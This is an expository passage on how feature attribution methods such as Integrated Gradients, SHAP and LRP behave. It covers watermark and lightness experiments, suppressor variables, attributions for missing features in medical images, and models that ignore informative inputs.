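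Whether the image contained the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance (R²). Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained only 2% or 3%. When networks trained without watermarks were compared with either of the other groups, the type of training explained between 3% and 33% of the variation, but the networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark higher relative importance, even though they had never learned to use it.

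Comparing 45% with 3% also makes learning look less important than it was, because the calculation pools images with and without the watermark, and training had little effect on the scores where there was no watermark to highlight. A more direct comparison uses the rise in the watermark's relative importance when it was added to an image. This rise was larger in networks that relied on the watermark than in those trained with it on half of each class, by about 14% under Integrated Gradients and about 40% under the αβ variant of LRP. So the scores contain some information about what the networks learned, but an engineer with a single network could not tell from a value of 1.8 which kind of training produced it.

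### Did the networks really ignore the watermark?

Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structures in the test image drive the scores, largely independently of the model. Their accuracy results cast some doubt on that independence. The accuracy of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark must have changed the networks' outputs. Accuracy fell further, to 84.7, when most of the watermarks were on dogs, which suggests that the watermark pushed the networks towards "cat" on average.

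This is unsurprising, because a network that has learned to recognise fur and ears has filters that respond to edges, and the letters of a watermark have edges too. The network never learned to use the watermark as a clue, but it does use those pixels in the sense that changing them changes its output, and a faithful method's scores have to reflect this. By completeness, a watermark that shifts the output by 0.1 also shifts the total of the Integrated Gradients scores by 0.1. A map's similarity to the output of an edge filter doesn't prove that the method is faulty either, because a faithful map of a network that responds to edges would also show edges.

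Still, the size of the scores doesn't match how strongly the networks react to the watermark. Adding watermarks to half of the test images lowered AUROC by 7.3 points in the networks that relied on them, 2.7 points in those trained without watermarks, and 0.7 points in those trained with watermarks on half of each class. If the scores matched these drops, the watermark would score highest in the networks that relied on it, but it doesn't. AUROC is only a rough measure of the reaction, though, because a network's outputs can change a good deal without changing how it ranks the images. A better check would measure how much adding the watermark to an image changes each network's output, and compare that with the change in the scores.

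The middle row is the hardest to reconcile with faithful scores. Judging by AUROC, those networks hardly reacted to the watermark, yet its pixels scored 1.7 times the average under most methods. Two steps in the calculation could produce this result even if every individual score were correct.

### Absolute values and multiplication by the input

Suppose part of a network computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, a − b, as an edge detector does. Both pixels have a brightness of 0.2, and a watermark raises both to 0.6. The difference is zero either way, so the watermark doesn't change the output.

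With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores each pixel as its weight times its brightness. The scores are 0.2 and −0.2 without the watermark, and 0.6 and −0.6 with it. They sum to zero in both cases because the two pixels together contribute nothing. But the sum of their absolute values rises from 0.4 to 1.2, so an analyst who ignores the signs would conclude that the region had become three times as important, even though the watermark didn't change its total contribution.

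Dropping the signs of attribution scores has misled people before. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, re-examined a test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a digit classifier's weights. The absolute Integrated Gradients scores before and after had a rank correlation of almost 1, as if the weights did not matter. Leaving out the black background, where the choice of baseline makes every score zero, reduced the correlation to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives roughly the same correlation. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. Absolute values can also remove a score's mathematical meaning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that SmoothGrad's average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while an average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any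 smoothed model.

Multiplying by the input brings the image into the scores. For a linear model and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients equals the gradient times the input. As Adebayo and colleagues note, the scores for a linear model with random weights therefore look like a noisy copy of the image. Bright regions tend to get large scores and dark ones small scores, whatever the model has learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example where this is misleading. Black pixels automatically get a score of zero, although the black parts of a camera very likely help the network to recognise it.

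Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. New networks trained on the recoded images were about as accurate as the earlier ones. The images contained the same information, but adding the watermark now lowered its relative importance under Gradient SHAP and the ε variant of LRP. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in both groups of networks that had seen watermarks in training.

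The two-pixel example behaves in the same way. In the reversed code, the watermark lowers both values from 0.8 to 0.4, so the total of the absolute scores falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The total falls because the baseline of zero now stands for white instead of black, and the light watermark brings the pixels closer to white. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) isolated this effect with a pair of digit classifiers that compute the same output, one reading pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients produced different maps for the two when the baseline was zero, but the maps agreed when the baseline for both was a black image.

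The AUROC of the networks trained on recoded images with watermarks mostly on dogs fell from 92.2 to 78.2 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so these networks had learned to use it. Yet under three of the five methods, the watermark lowered the scores in its own region. Because of this reversal, an engineer reading those maps could easily have concluded that the networks had not learned to use the watermark.

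Deconvolution and the αβ variant of LRP still gave the watermark a higher score in the reversed code. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel values, which would explain its result, but it was no better than the other methods at separating learned from unlearned watermarks. Removing the multiplication therefore isn't enough to tell them apart. Relative importance also discards the overall size of the scores, so a region can score twice the average in a map where all the scores are tiny.

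### Making whole images lighter or darker

A second experiment changed a property of the whole image. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In one version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened a quarter. In the baseline version, every picture had the same distribution of lightness values.

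Networks trained on data where lightness predicted the class came to depend heavily on it. Their AUROC was 96.8 on similar data and 64.3 on data where lightness did not predict the class. The other two groups of networks had AUROCs between 87 and 90 on every test set. The researchers then measured the lightness channel's share of the total absolute attribution.

In all three groups of networks, four of the five methods gave lightness higher scores on lightened pictures and lower scores on darkened ones. Arithmetic alone would produce much of this difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average lightness was one third in the darkened pictures, one half in the unaltered ones and two thirds in the lightened ones. If the slopes stayed the same, multiplying them by the input would make the lightness scores twice as high for a lightened picture as for a darkened one.

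Yet a dark picture was just as strong a clue as a light one, since the researchers had darkened animals as often as they had lightened vehicles. So the lightness channel got its lowest scores on pictures whose darkness indicated the class. Deconvolution was the exception, because its scores for lightness rose slightly on both darkened and lightened pictures when lightness had predicted the class in training, and did not noticeably change otherwise. A method that reveals what a network learned should behave this way, but the effect was small and did not appear with the watermarks.

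These results all come from one fairly simple type of convolutional network, with the methods at their default settings. They are a good reason to distrust a ranking of image regions by absolute score. They are much weaker evidence about signed scores for a table of patient records, where an analyst can choose each column's baseline with some care.

### Features that help without predicting anything

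The watermark on half of the images in each class carries no information about the animal, but it covers part of the picture. A good network might use the uncovered parts of the logo to subtract the logo from the rest of the picture. A feature like this, which is unrelated to the outcome but helps remove noise from another feature, is called a suppressor.

In the standard example, the outcome y is 1 or −1, and n is noise. One feature is their sum, x₁ = y + n, and the other is the noise alone, x₂ = n. The model x₁ − x₂ therefore recovers y exactly. If n is also 1 or −1, independently of y, there are four equally likely cases.

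| Outcome y | Noise n | x₁ = y + n | x₂ = n | Model: x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing only x₂ does not help predict y, because each value of x₂ occurs equally often with both outcomes. Knowing only x₁ gives the right answer in 75% of cases, because x₁ determines y when it is 2 or −2 but leaves both outcomes equally likely when it is 0. Knowing both inputs gives the right answer in every case. The best linear model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁, even though x₂ has no marginal association with y. If x₂ recorded the noise at a third of its size, its weight would have to be −3.

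With a baseline of zero, which is also the average of each feature, Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP give each feature its weight times its value. In the second row of the table, x₁, which records the outcome, scores 0, and x₂, which is unrelated to the outcome, scores 1. Observational SHAP gives each feature one half in that row. Averaged over the four cases, its absolute scores are three quarters for x₁ and one quarter for x₂, so it doesn't give the suppressor, x₂, a score of zero either.

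Suppressors occur in real data too. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood sugar test. In its simplified model, a healthy person's reading is about 85 plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, and diabetes adds 40. A reading of 125 points to diabetes in someone who has eaten nothing, but is normal for someone who has eaten 100 grams. For a given reading, a good diagnostic model therefore predicts a lower risk after a larger breakfast. Anyone who reads the scores as facts about diabetes would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against it.

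Neuroscientists know the problem from models that use a brain scan to infer what a person is seeing. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) shows that such a model can give a large negative weight to a voxel (a small cube of the scan) that contains only noise. This happens because the voxel shares that noise with another voxel that carries the signal.

### Does importance require an association with the outcome?

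*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a method should call a feature important only if the feature has a marginal statistical association with the outcome. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Under this requirement, x₂ would have to score zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the scores for a generalised version of the example and shows that the gradient, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence curves all violate the requirement. The activation pattern satisfies it by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

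The case for the requirement rests mainly on how people use explanations. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that people use attributions to find faults, make discoveries or choose what to change in the world, and that all of these uses assume the highlighted feature is linked to the outcome. A doctor who sees that a model uses a patient's sex may think that sex affects the disease, when the model is only using it to correct a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women.

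A hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, may be discriminating, or it may be removing a bias that the attribute introduced into another feature, such as a test score. In the second case, an auditor who insisted on dropping the attribute would put the bias back.

The reply is that a faithful account of the model must include x₂. If the instrument that measures x₂ breaks and always returns zero, the model's output becomes x₁, which is uninformative in half of all cases. An engineer who saw a score of zero for x₂ would have had no reason to expect this.

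A better method can't resolve the disagreement, because the association requirement contradicts an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed along with Integrated Gradients. Under the axiom, if an input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Suppose the third row of the table is the baseline and the second row is the input. They differ only in x₂, and the output goes from −1 to 1, so x₂ must get a non-zero score. But x₂ must get a score of zero to meet the association requirement, so no method can satisfy both for this model.

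Haufe and colleagues would question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all, because when the noise changes in the real world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. This explains why the model subtracts x₂, but it doesn't show that the model could do without it. The model has to read x₂ to keep the output the same. Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation is enough for every purpose.

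The requirement is also a problem for features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe consider an outcome that is the product of two independent inputs. If each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither gives any information about the outcome alone, but together they determine it, like the switches of the staircase lamp. A method that met the requirement would have to rate both inputs as unimportant.

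The proposed solution, cc-Shapley, keeps the combinations but changes how the calculation treats the other features. It measures how the outcome would vary with breakfast if someone set everybody's blood sugar reading to 125, rather than how it varies among people who happen to have that reading. Setting the reading breaks its connection with both diabetes and breakfast, so breakfast scores zero, which is correct for a question about the causes of diabetes. The calculation requires knowledge of which variables influence which. It also describes the outcome and not the model, so an engineer couldn't learn from it that the model uses the breakfast column.

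The association requirement restricts only which features may score high, so a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it. Wilming and colleagues chose one of their two performance measures so that it hardly penalises low scores for informative features, since a model need not use all of them. In their benchmark of small artificial images, one corner contained only signal and another contained only a suppressor. Permutation importance and LRP gave the signal much less importance than the suppressor.

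If we test the data and the model separately, we don't have to choose between the two senses of importance. Clark and colleagues point out that combining a trained model with tests of each feature against the outcome can distinguish informative features that the model uses, informative features that it doesn't use, suppressors, and features that are neither informative nor useful. In the worked example, x₂ fails the test of association but has a weight of −1, which identifies it as a suppressor. One of the lamp's switches would also fail the test even though the model used it, so telling an interaction from a suppressor also requires examining how the features behave together.

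## Can an attribution show that a prediction rests on something missing from the input?

A network may never have learned that a watermark predicts the class, as with the networks trained on pictures without watermarks. Or it may have learned the rule and treat the lack of a watermark as evidence for "cat". In that case, the watermark matters to every prediction, including those for pictures that don't contain one.

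An attribution method can easily score a missing symptom in a table of patient records. If a patient had no fever, the fever column holds a 0, which the method scores like any other value. In a photograph, only the pixels can receive a score, and all of them may score close to zero even when the prediction rests on something the photograph doesn't show.

Suppose a classifier returns 1, for "healthy", unless it finds a bright spot somewhere in a scan. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline uses increasingly bright copies of a healthy scan. None of them contains a spot, so the output stays at 1 and every pixel scores exactly zero. SHAP does slightly better if its baselines are other scans. If half of those have a spot, their average output is 0.5, and the scores for the healthy scan must add up to the remaining 0.5. But if the spot could be anywhere in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that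 total is spread over about 50,000 pixels, or roughly 0.00001 each. So the scores can reveal that a prediction rests on a missing feature only if the baseline contains that feature, and they reveal it clearly only if the feature could have appeared in few places.

### An empty edge as evidence

Zhou and colleagues give an example with only two such places. Every positive image has a watermark at the top edge, and every negative image has one at the bottom edge. A network can classify these images perfectly by checking the top edge, the bottom edge or both. If it checks only the top edge, it recognises a negative image by the absence of a watermark there.

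Suppose the network outputs 1 for positive images and 0 for negative images, and the two classes have the same number of images. The correct SHAP scores for a negative image depend on what the network checks.

| What the network checks | Top edge (empty) | Bottom edge (watermark) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top edge | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only the bottom edge | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both, with equal weight | −0.25 | −0.25 |

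Some earlier benchmarks counted attribution as correct only in the region altered for the image's class, which for a negative image is the bottom edge. If a network uses only the top edge, a correct explanation scores 0% on such a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution anywhere in the joint effective region, which contains every place that any of the alterations can affect. Here that region is both edges, and all three explanations score 100%.

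The joint region makes the test fair but lenient, because an explanation that highlights the bottom edge also scores 100%, even if the network doesn't use that edge. Finding out which edge the network uses requires querying it directly, for example by erasing the watermark at the bottom and leaving the top edge empty. If the network uses only the top edge, its output will not change.

### Why missing watermarks are harder to detect

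In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with randomised labels, only one class had watermarks, so an accurate network had to rely on the same part of the image for both classes. The watermark was the letters "IMG" and four random digits, placed randomly inside a fixed rectangle. The whole rectangle counted as the effective region. The attribution methods often detected the watermark's presence better than its absence.

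Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network probably learns to locate the watermark and predicts the negative class if it finds none. If so, no particular part of an image without a watermark triggers that prediction, so there is no obvious place for a high score.

Their other reason applies to methods that alter the image. LIME, for example, hides parts of the picture and records how the output changes. It can hide a watermark, but hiding parts of a clean picture can't add "IMG" and four digits to it, so LIME never tests the change that would reveal the network's dependence on the empty rectangle. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient doesn't involve hiding anything, and it still followed the predicted range only for images with the watermark when the birds were partly informative.

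### Neurons that respond to absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this kind of dependence for any neuron in a network, including its outputs. They use "concept" for a family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. A neuron z *encodes the absence* of a concept, in the context of an input x, if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

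$$z\big([x,\,C=1]\big) < z\big([x,\,C=0]\big)$$

C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and the rest of the input stays the same. Any drop, however small, meets the definition.

A neuron can respond to the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight on a detector for that concept and something else activates it, such as another concept or a constant. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an image with 8 to 12 red and blue pixels also contained a green one. After training, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green.

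A simplified version of that output is 0.1 times the number of red and blue pixels, minus 2 if there is a green pixel. If an image has ten red and blue pixels and no green one, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each coloured pixel 0.1 and every other pixel zero. Only the red and blue pixels receive any attribution, although their number has nothing to do with the class, and there is no green pixel to receive any. Integrated Gradients had the same problem with the trained network.

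Attribution methods usually explain the output for the predicted class on an image of that class. If a network recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout, photographs of setters will rarely contain the snout, so no pixel can receive its score. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the scores for "Irish setter" on pictures of other breeds and look for regions that score negative, a procedure they call non-target attribution. In the simplified example, the green pixel in an image of the other class scores −2 for the output "no green pixel".

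Hesse and colleagues make a matching change to feature visualisation, which searches for the inputs that activate a neuron most. Those inputs don't show what suppresses the neuron, so the researchers also search for the inputs that activate it least. They use the neuron's value before the activation function, because a ReLU would turn all negative values into zero.

### Absences in ImageNet networks

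Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary image classifiers encode absences. They examined the last layer before the classification step in three networks trained on ImageNet. Each channel in that layer is a set of neurons that applies the same filter across the image. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner, and measured the activation again. The patches came from photographs and were either random or the ones that activated the channel most or least. The table gives the average activations.

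| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The difference between the least activating and the random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 neurons in ViT-B/16.

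These counts are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose each patch because it gave the channel a low value, and in VGG19 and ResNet-50 they averaged the activation over all positions in the image. Strongly negative values in one corner can lower that average even if nothing changes elsewhere. A channel that responds this way meets the definition of an encoded absence, but that doesn't show that the absence affects the network's answer.

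A further experiment with ResNet-50 tested whether patches could change the predicted class. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. But a patch with another dog's face also provides evidence for that other dog. When the researchers prevented every neuron from rising above its original activation, so that the patches could only suppress activations, the predicted class changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% with random patches. Through suppression alone, the least activating patches therefore changed about one more prediction in twenty than random patches did. Hesse and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches for only one channel per image.

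They also looked at what the suppressing patches showed. One channel that responds to Border collies responds least to patches showing parts of Leonbergers, another large, long-haired breed. It would make sense for a model to use the absence of such features to rule out similar breeds, but the evidence that it does so comes from a handful of illustrated channels, and the researchers picked three of the eight candidate patches by hand for each picture.

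### A shortcut that survives in the other class

Missing evidence can also undermine attempts to correct a faulty model. In a public collection of skin photographs, pictures of benign lesions often contain colourful patches, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this association by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

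A common remedy is to penalise the network during training for any attribution inside the patch. Usually the penalty covers only the output for the correct class, which here is "benign". Hesse and colleagues added the same penalty for "malignant":

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\,\big(a_{\text{benign}} + a_{\text{malignant}}\big)$$

Here a is the average size of an output's Integrated Gradients scores inside the patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly, averaged over the two classes.

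| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99 | 51 | 2 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 92 | 77 | 41 |
| Penalty for both outputs | 89 | 81 | 59 |

With the usual penalty, the network largely stopped counting the patch as evidence for "benign". But the patch still lowered the separate output for "malignant", so the network still used the patch's absence as a sign of cancer. A map for the "benign" output would not have revealed this, whereas the non-target map for "malignant" gave the patch clearly negative scores.

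Hesse and colleagues conclude that the double penalty removed the bias, because a network trained without patches scored the same 81% on patch-free images. Their other results suggest that some bias remained. The network with the double penalty recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one, while a patch raised its accuracy on benign lesions from 74% to 91%. The patch therefore still pushed the network towards "benign", though less than before.

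The extra penalty also helped when only half of the training images followed the pattern, raising accuracy with the patches on malignant images from 46% to 64%. With a Vision Transformer trained on the original version of the data, accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Calculating the penalty roughly doubled the compute needed for training with two classes, and the compute needed grows with the number of classes.

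### What a negative score proves

Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative score does not by itself prove that the model encodes an absence, because attribution maps are noisy. Reading a negative region as suppression also assumes that whatever replaced it would be neutral, but removing one thing from a real photograph always reveals or inserts another.

Their own check shows how large the problem can be. On malignant skin images without a patch, the negative scores for "malignant" averaged 927 on their scale. After the researchers inserted a patch, the average rose to 1,469, so most of the negative attribution was present before the patch was added. The output changed more clearly, falling from −0.06 to −0.73.

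Inserting the suspected concept and watching the output is thus the stronger test, but it requires a concept to test, which non-target attribution can help identify. Calculating this attribution for every class on every ImageNet image would take a lot of compute, so Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the least activating patches first and scoring only the images they come from.

### Explaining a diagnosis of "no tumour"

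A classifier that reports a clear brain scan raises the same problem in a harder form, because a tumour could have been almost anywhere. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out what an explanation of such a result would have to achieve. They treat the classifier as a causal model in which the pixels determine the output. A set of pixels, with the values they have in the scan, explains "no tumour" under these conditions:

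- Fixing those pixels at those values produces "no tumour" with a probability of at least β when the rest of the image varies.
- Among images that have those values and get that output, a share of at least α could be turned into "tumour" by a minimal change that involves at least one of the pixels.
- No smaller selection from the set would do.

Because tumours are rare, a single pixel could pass as an explanation for "no tumour". If 999 scans in 1,000 are clear, fixing almost any one pixel still leaves a 99.9% chance of "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern therefore calculate the probabilities for patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and require α and β to be very close to 1. If 40% of those patients have tumours, fixing one ordinary pixel leaves only about a 60% chance of "no tumour". A valid explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

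Finding such a set is difficult because explanation tools usually rank the pixels and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. A missing tumour gives no obvious ranking, since every part of the brain matters about equally. Chockler and Halpern suggest using medical knowledge instead. If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can have, a net of pixels that can't belong to a tumour is enough, provided its gaps are too small for a tumour to fit through. For example, if every tumour fills at least a square of 10 by 10 pixels, a net of single pixels spaced ten pixels apart in both directions touches every possible tumour. In a scan of 200 by 200 pixels, that takes 400 pixels instead of 40,000.

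*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) also defines explanations of absence in terms of actual causality, the theory of what caused a particular event. Its tool, nito, uses the classifier and a dataset to compute an explanation template in advance, then projects the template onto each new scan. The tool needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for proprietary models. It builds on explanations from ReX, a program that searches for a minimal set of pixels enough to produce a given classification by covering parts of the image and querying the classifier.

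Kelly et al. tried nito on several medical datasets to demonstrate its use for solid tumours, and they discuss where the implementation departs from the theory. The template exists before the patient's scan, so it is probably better evidence of what the classifier responds to in general than of why this scan came out clear.

A later method gives an answer for the individual scan. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that covering parts of a scan is a good way to locate a tumour but is less informative when the classifier found none. Their algorithm instead looks for a change that would make the classifier report one. It finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour" and takes the pixel values that ReX identified as responsible for that label. It then gradually shifts a small rectangle of the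 clear scan towards those values until the classifier changes its answer. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. It changed the answer for 85% of the brain scans within a limit of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, and for 67% of the skin photographs within a looser limit of 0.48. Some other methods succeeded more often on the skin photographs when larger changes were allowed, but they altered the pictures far more. Pasting in the responsible pixels from the most similar positive image could replace the entire lesion, and a diffusion model, which generates a new image, sometimes produced a completely different picture.

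The edit may not look like a real tumour. If a small smudge changes the answer, the doctor has reason to worry about the classifier. The method is perhaps most useful when the classifier has missed a tumour that the doctor can see, because the edit shows one change that would have made the classifier report it. For a scan that really is clear, an edit at one spot shows that a tumour-like pattern there would have changed the answer, but not whether the classifier would have noticed one elsewhere in the brain.

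## If the model ignores an input, is that input unrelated to the outcome?

Suppose the hospital checks the low score by switching the "lives alone" entry on and off for thousands of patients, and none of the readmission model's predictions change. It can then be confident that the model ignores the entry, but it still can't conclude that living alone is unrelated to readmission. A model may ignore an informative input because it can't represent the pattern, its training doesn't reward learning it, the data are too few or too noisy, or other inputs already supply the same information.

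### Patterns the model cannot express

Someone flips two fair coins, and the outcome is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they match. Computer scientists call this function exclusive or (XOR), and the two switches of the staircase lamp work the same way.

| First coin | Second coin | Outcome | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
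| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A linear model adds a constant to a slope times each input. The best constant makes the average prediction ½, which leaves two slopes to choose, b and c:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12+b\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+c\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

Averaged over the four cases, the squared error of this model is

$$\frac{1+b^2+c^2}{4}$$

Any nonzero slope increases the error, so the best linear model always predicts 0.5. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give each coin a score of zero. These scores are correct because the model uses neither coin, even though the two coins together determine the outcome.

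If an analyst adds the product of the two coins as a third input, the linear model predicts the outcome perfectly and gives each coin a slope of 1, because the outcome equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A million more flips without that input would not change the slopes.

The exact zeros depend on the coins being fair. If the first coin lands on 1 in 60% of flips, the best linear model gives the second coin a slope of −0.2, even though turning over the second coin always changes the outcome by 1. Interactions in real data will therefore often have some effect on a linear model's slopes, but the slopes can be much smaller than the input's effect on the outcome.

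Straight lines also miss U-shaped patterns. If low and high body temperatures are equally dangerous, and patients are spread evenly around the normal value, the best line through the data is flat. In the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak features, did poorly when the outcome depended on the squares of the features. A model that adds up a separate curve for each feature can fit the U shape. But it would still fail on the coins, because a curve through only two values is no more flexible than a line.

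### Patterns the training loss does not reward

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. For numerical outcomes this is usually the squared error. If the inputs are x and the model predicts c, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\mid X=x\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X=x)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]-c\big)^2$$

The choice of c doesn't affect the variance, so the best prediction is the average outcome at x. A feature that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average can't reduce the loss.

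For example, suppose a bus journey takes 19 or 21 minutes outside rush hour and 10 or 30 minutes during it, with equal probability. The best prediction is 20 minutes at any time of day, so a model trained on squared error has no reason to use the time of day. But it matters to a passenger whose train leaves in 25 minutes, because she always catches the train outside rush hour and misses it half the time during rush hour. A model trained to predict whether the journey takes more than 25 minutes would rely heavily on the time of day.

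Other losses lead models to ignore different kinds of relationships. An insurer might find that a swimming pool raises the chance of a £10,000 claim from 1% to 2%. Under squared error, the best predictions are the averages, £100 without a pool and £200 with one. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is £0 in both cases, so the model ignores the pool.

Raskutti and colleagues point out that if dropping a feature doesn't increase the lowest achievable squared error, this shows only that the average outcome doesn't depend on the feature once the others are known. To rule out any dependence, the loss must score the whole predicted distribution, and some further assumptions must hold.

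### Patterns that training does not find

Even when a model could represent a pattern and would predict better with it, training may not find it. The simplest reason is a shortage of data. Take a feature measured in standard deviations and independent of the others, with a true slope of β. Ignoring it adds β² to the expected squared error. Estimating its slope from n cases introduces an error of its own, which adds about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Including the feature therefore pays only if

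$$n>\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

With a slope of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, including the feature improves predictions on average only when there are more than 100 cases. An analyst who has 50 patients and wants the most accurate predictions should leave the feature out, but shouldn't report that it has no effect.

Many training methods include a penalty, called regularisation, designed to remove weak features. The lasso's penalty grows with the absolute size of each slope. In a common version with a penalty of 0.1, the slope of a standardised feature unrelated to the others moves 0.1 closer to zero. A slope of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and a slope of 0.08 becomes exactly zero. Collecting more data won't bring the feature back if the penalty stays fixed.

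Training can also fail to find a model that uses the input, even when one exists. A decision tree can predict the outcome from the two coins with two yes/no questions. But most programs grow a tree one question at a time, choosing the question that immediately reduces the error most. Asking about one coin doesn't reduce the error, since the outcome is still 1 in half of the cases on either branch. Raskutti and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on three pairs of features in this way, and added twelve irrelevant features. They then fitted ensembles of trees with and without each feature to see whether leaving it out hurt the predictions. In principle this test can detect such pairs, but the ensembles didn't estimate the interactions accurately enough for it to work.

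A model may also learn only one of several patterns that predict the outcome. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images of coloured objects, and it classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge. The objects in the centre were equally informative, but the network had little to gain from learning to use them as well.

### Which gene did the biologists disturb?

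In genomics, researchers have found models that largely ignore an input known to matter. The models are trained on perturbation experiments, in which biologists switch off or turn up a chosen gene in each cell and then measure the activity of thousands of genes. The models predict how cells would respond to disturbing a gene that the training data don't cover. The input they largely ignore is the identity of the disturbed gene, although the measurements show that disturbing different genes produces different responses.

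Disturbed cells also have a good deal in common, whichever gene the biologists chose. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, examined one dataset in which 46% of the disturbed cells were in G1, an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of the undisturbed ones. They attribute this to damaged chromosomes, which tend to stop these cells from dividing. A model that learns only such shared effects can look successful. Raskutti and colleagues describe it with two conditions:

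$$I\big(A;f(G)\big)>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I\big(G;f(G)\mid A=1\big)=0$$

G is the disturbed gene, or "none" for an undisturbed cell. A is 1 for disturbed cells and 0 for the rest, and f(G) is the model's prediction. I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. Under these conditions, the model predicts one response for undisturbed cells and another for all disturbed cells, whichever gene the biologists chose.

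Some published models come close to ignoring an input. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, partly on an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. For most of the genes whose activity they examined, three models (scGPT, UCE and scBERT) made the same predictions whichever genes were perturbed. The predictions of two others, GEARS and scFoundation, varied considerably less than the measurements did. In a separate test on single genes that were absent from training, none of the deep learning models they could include consistently beat a baseline that always predicts the average of the training data.

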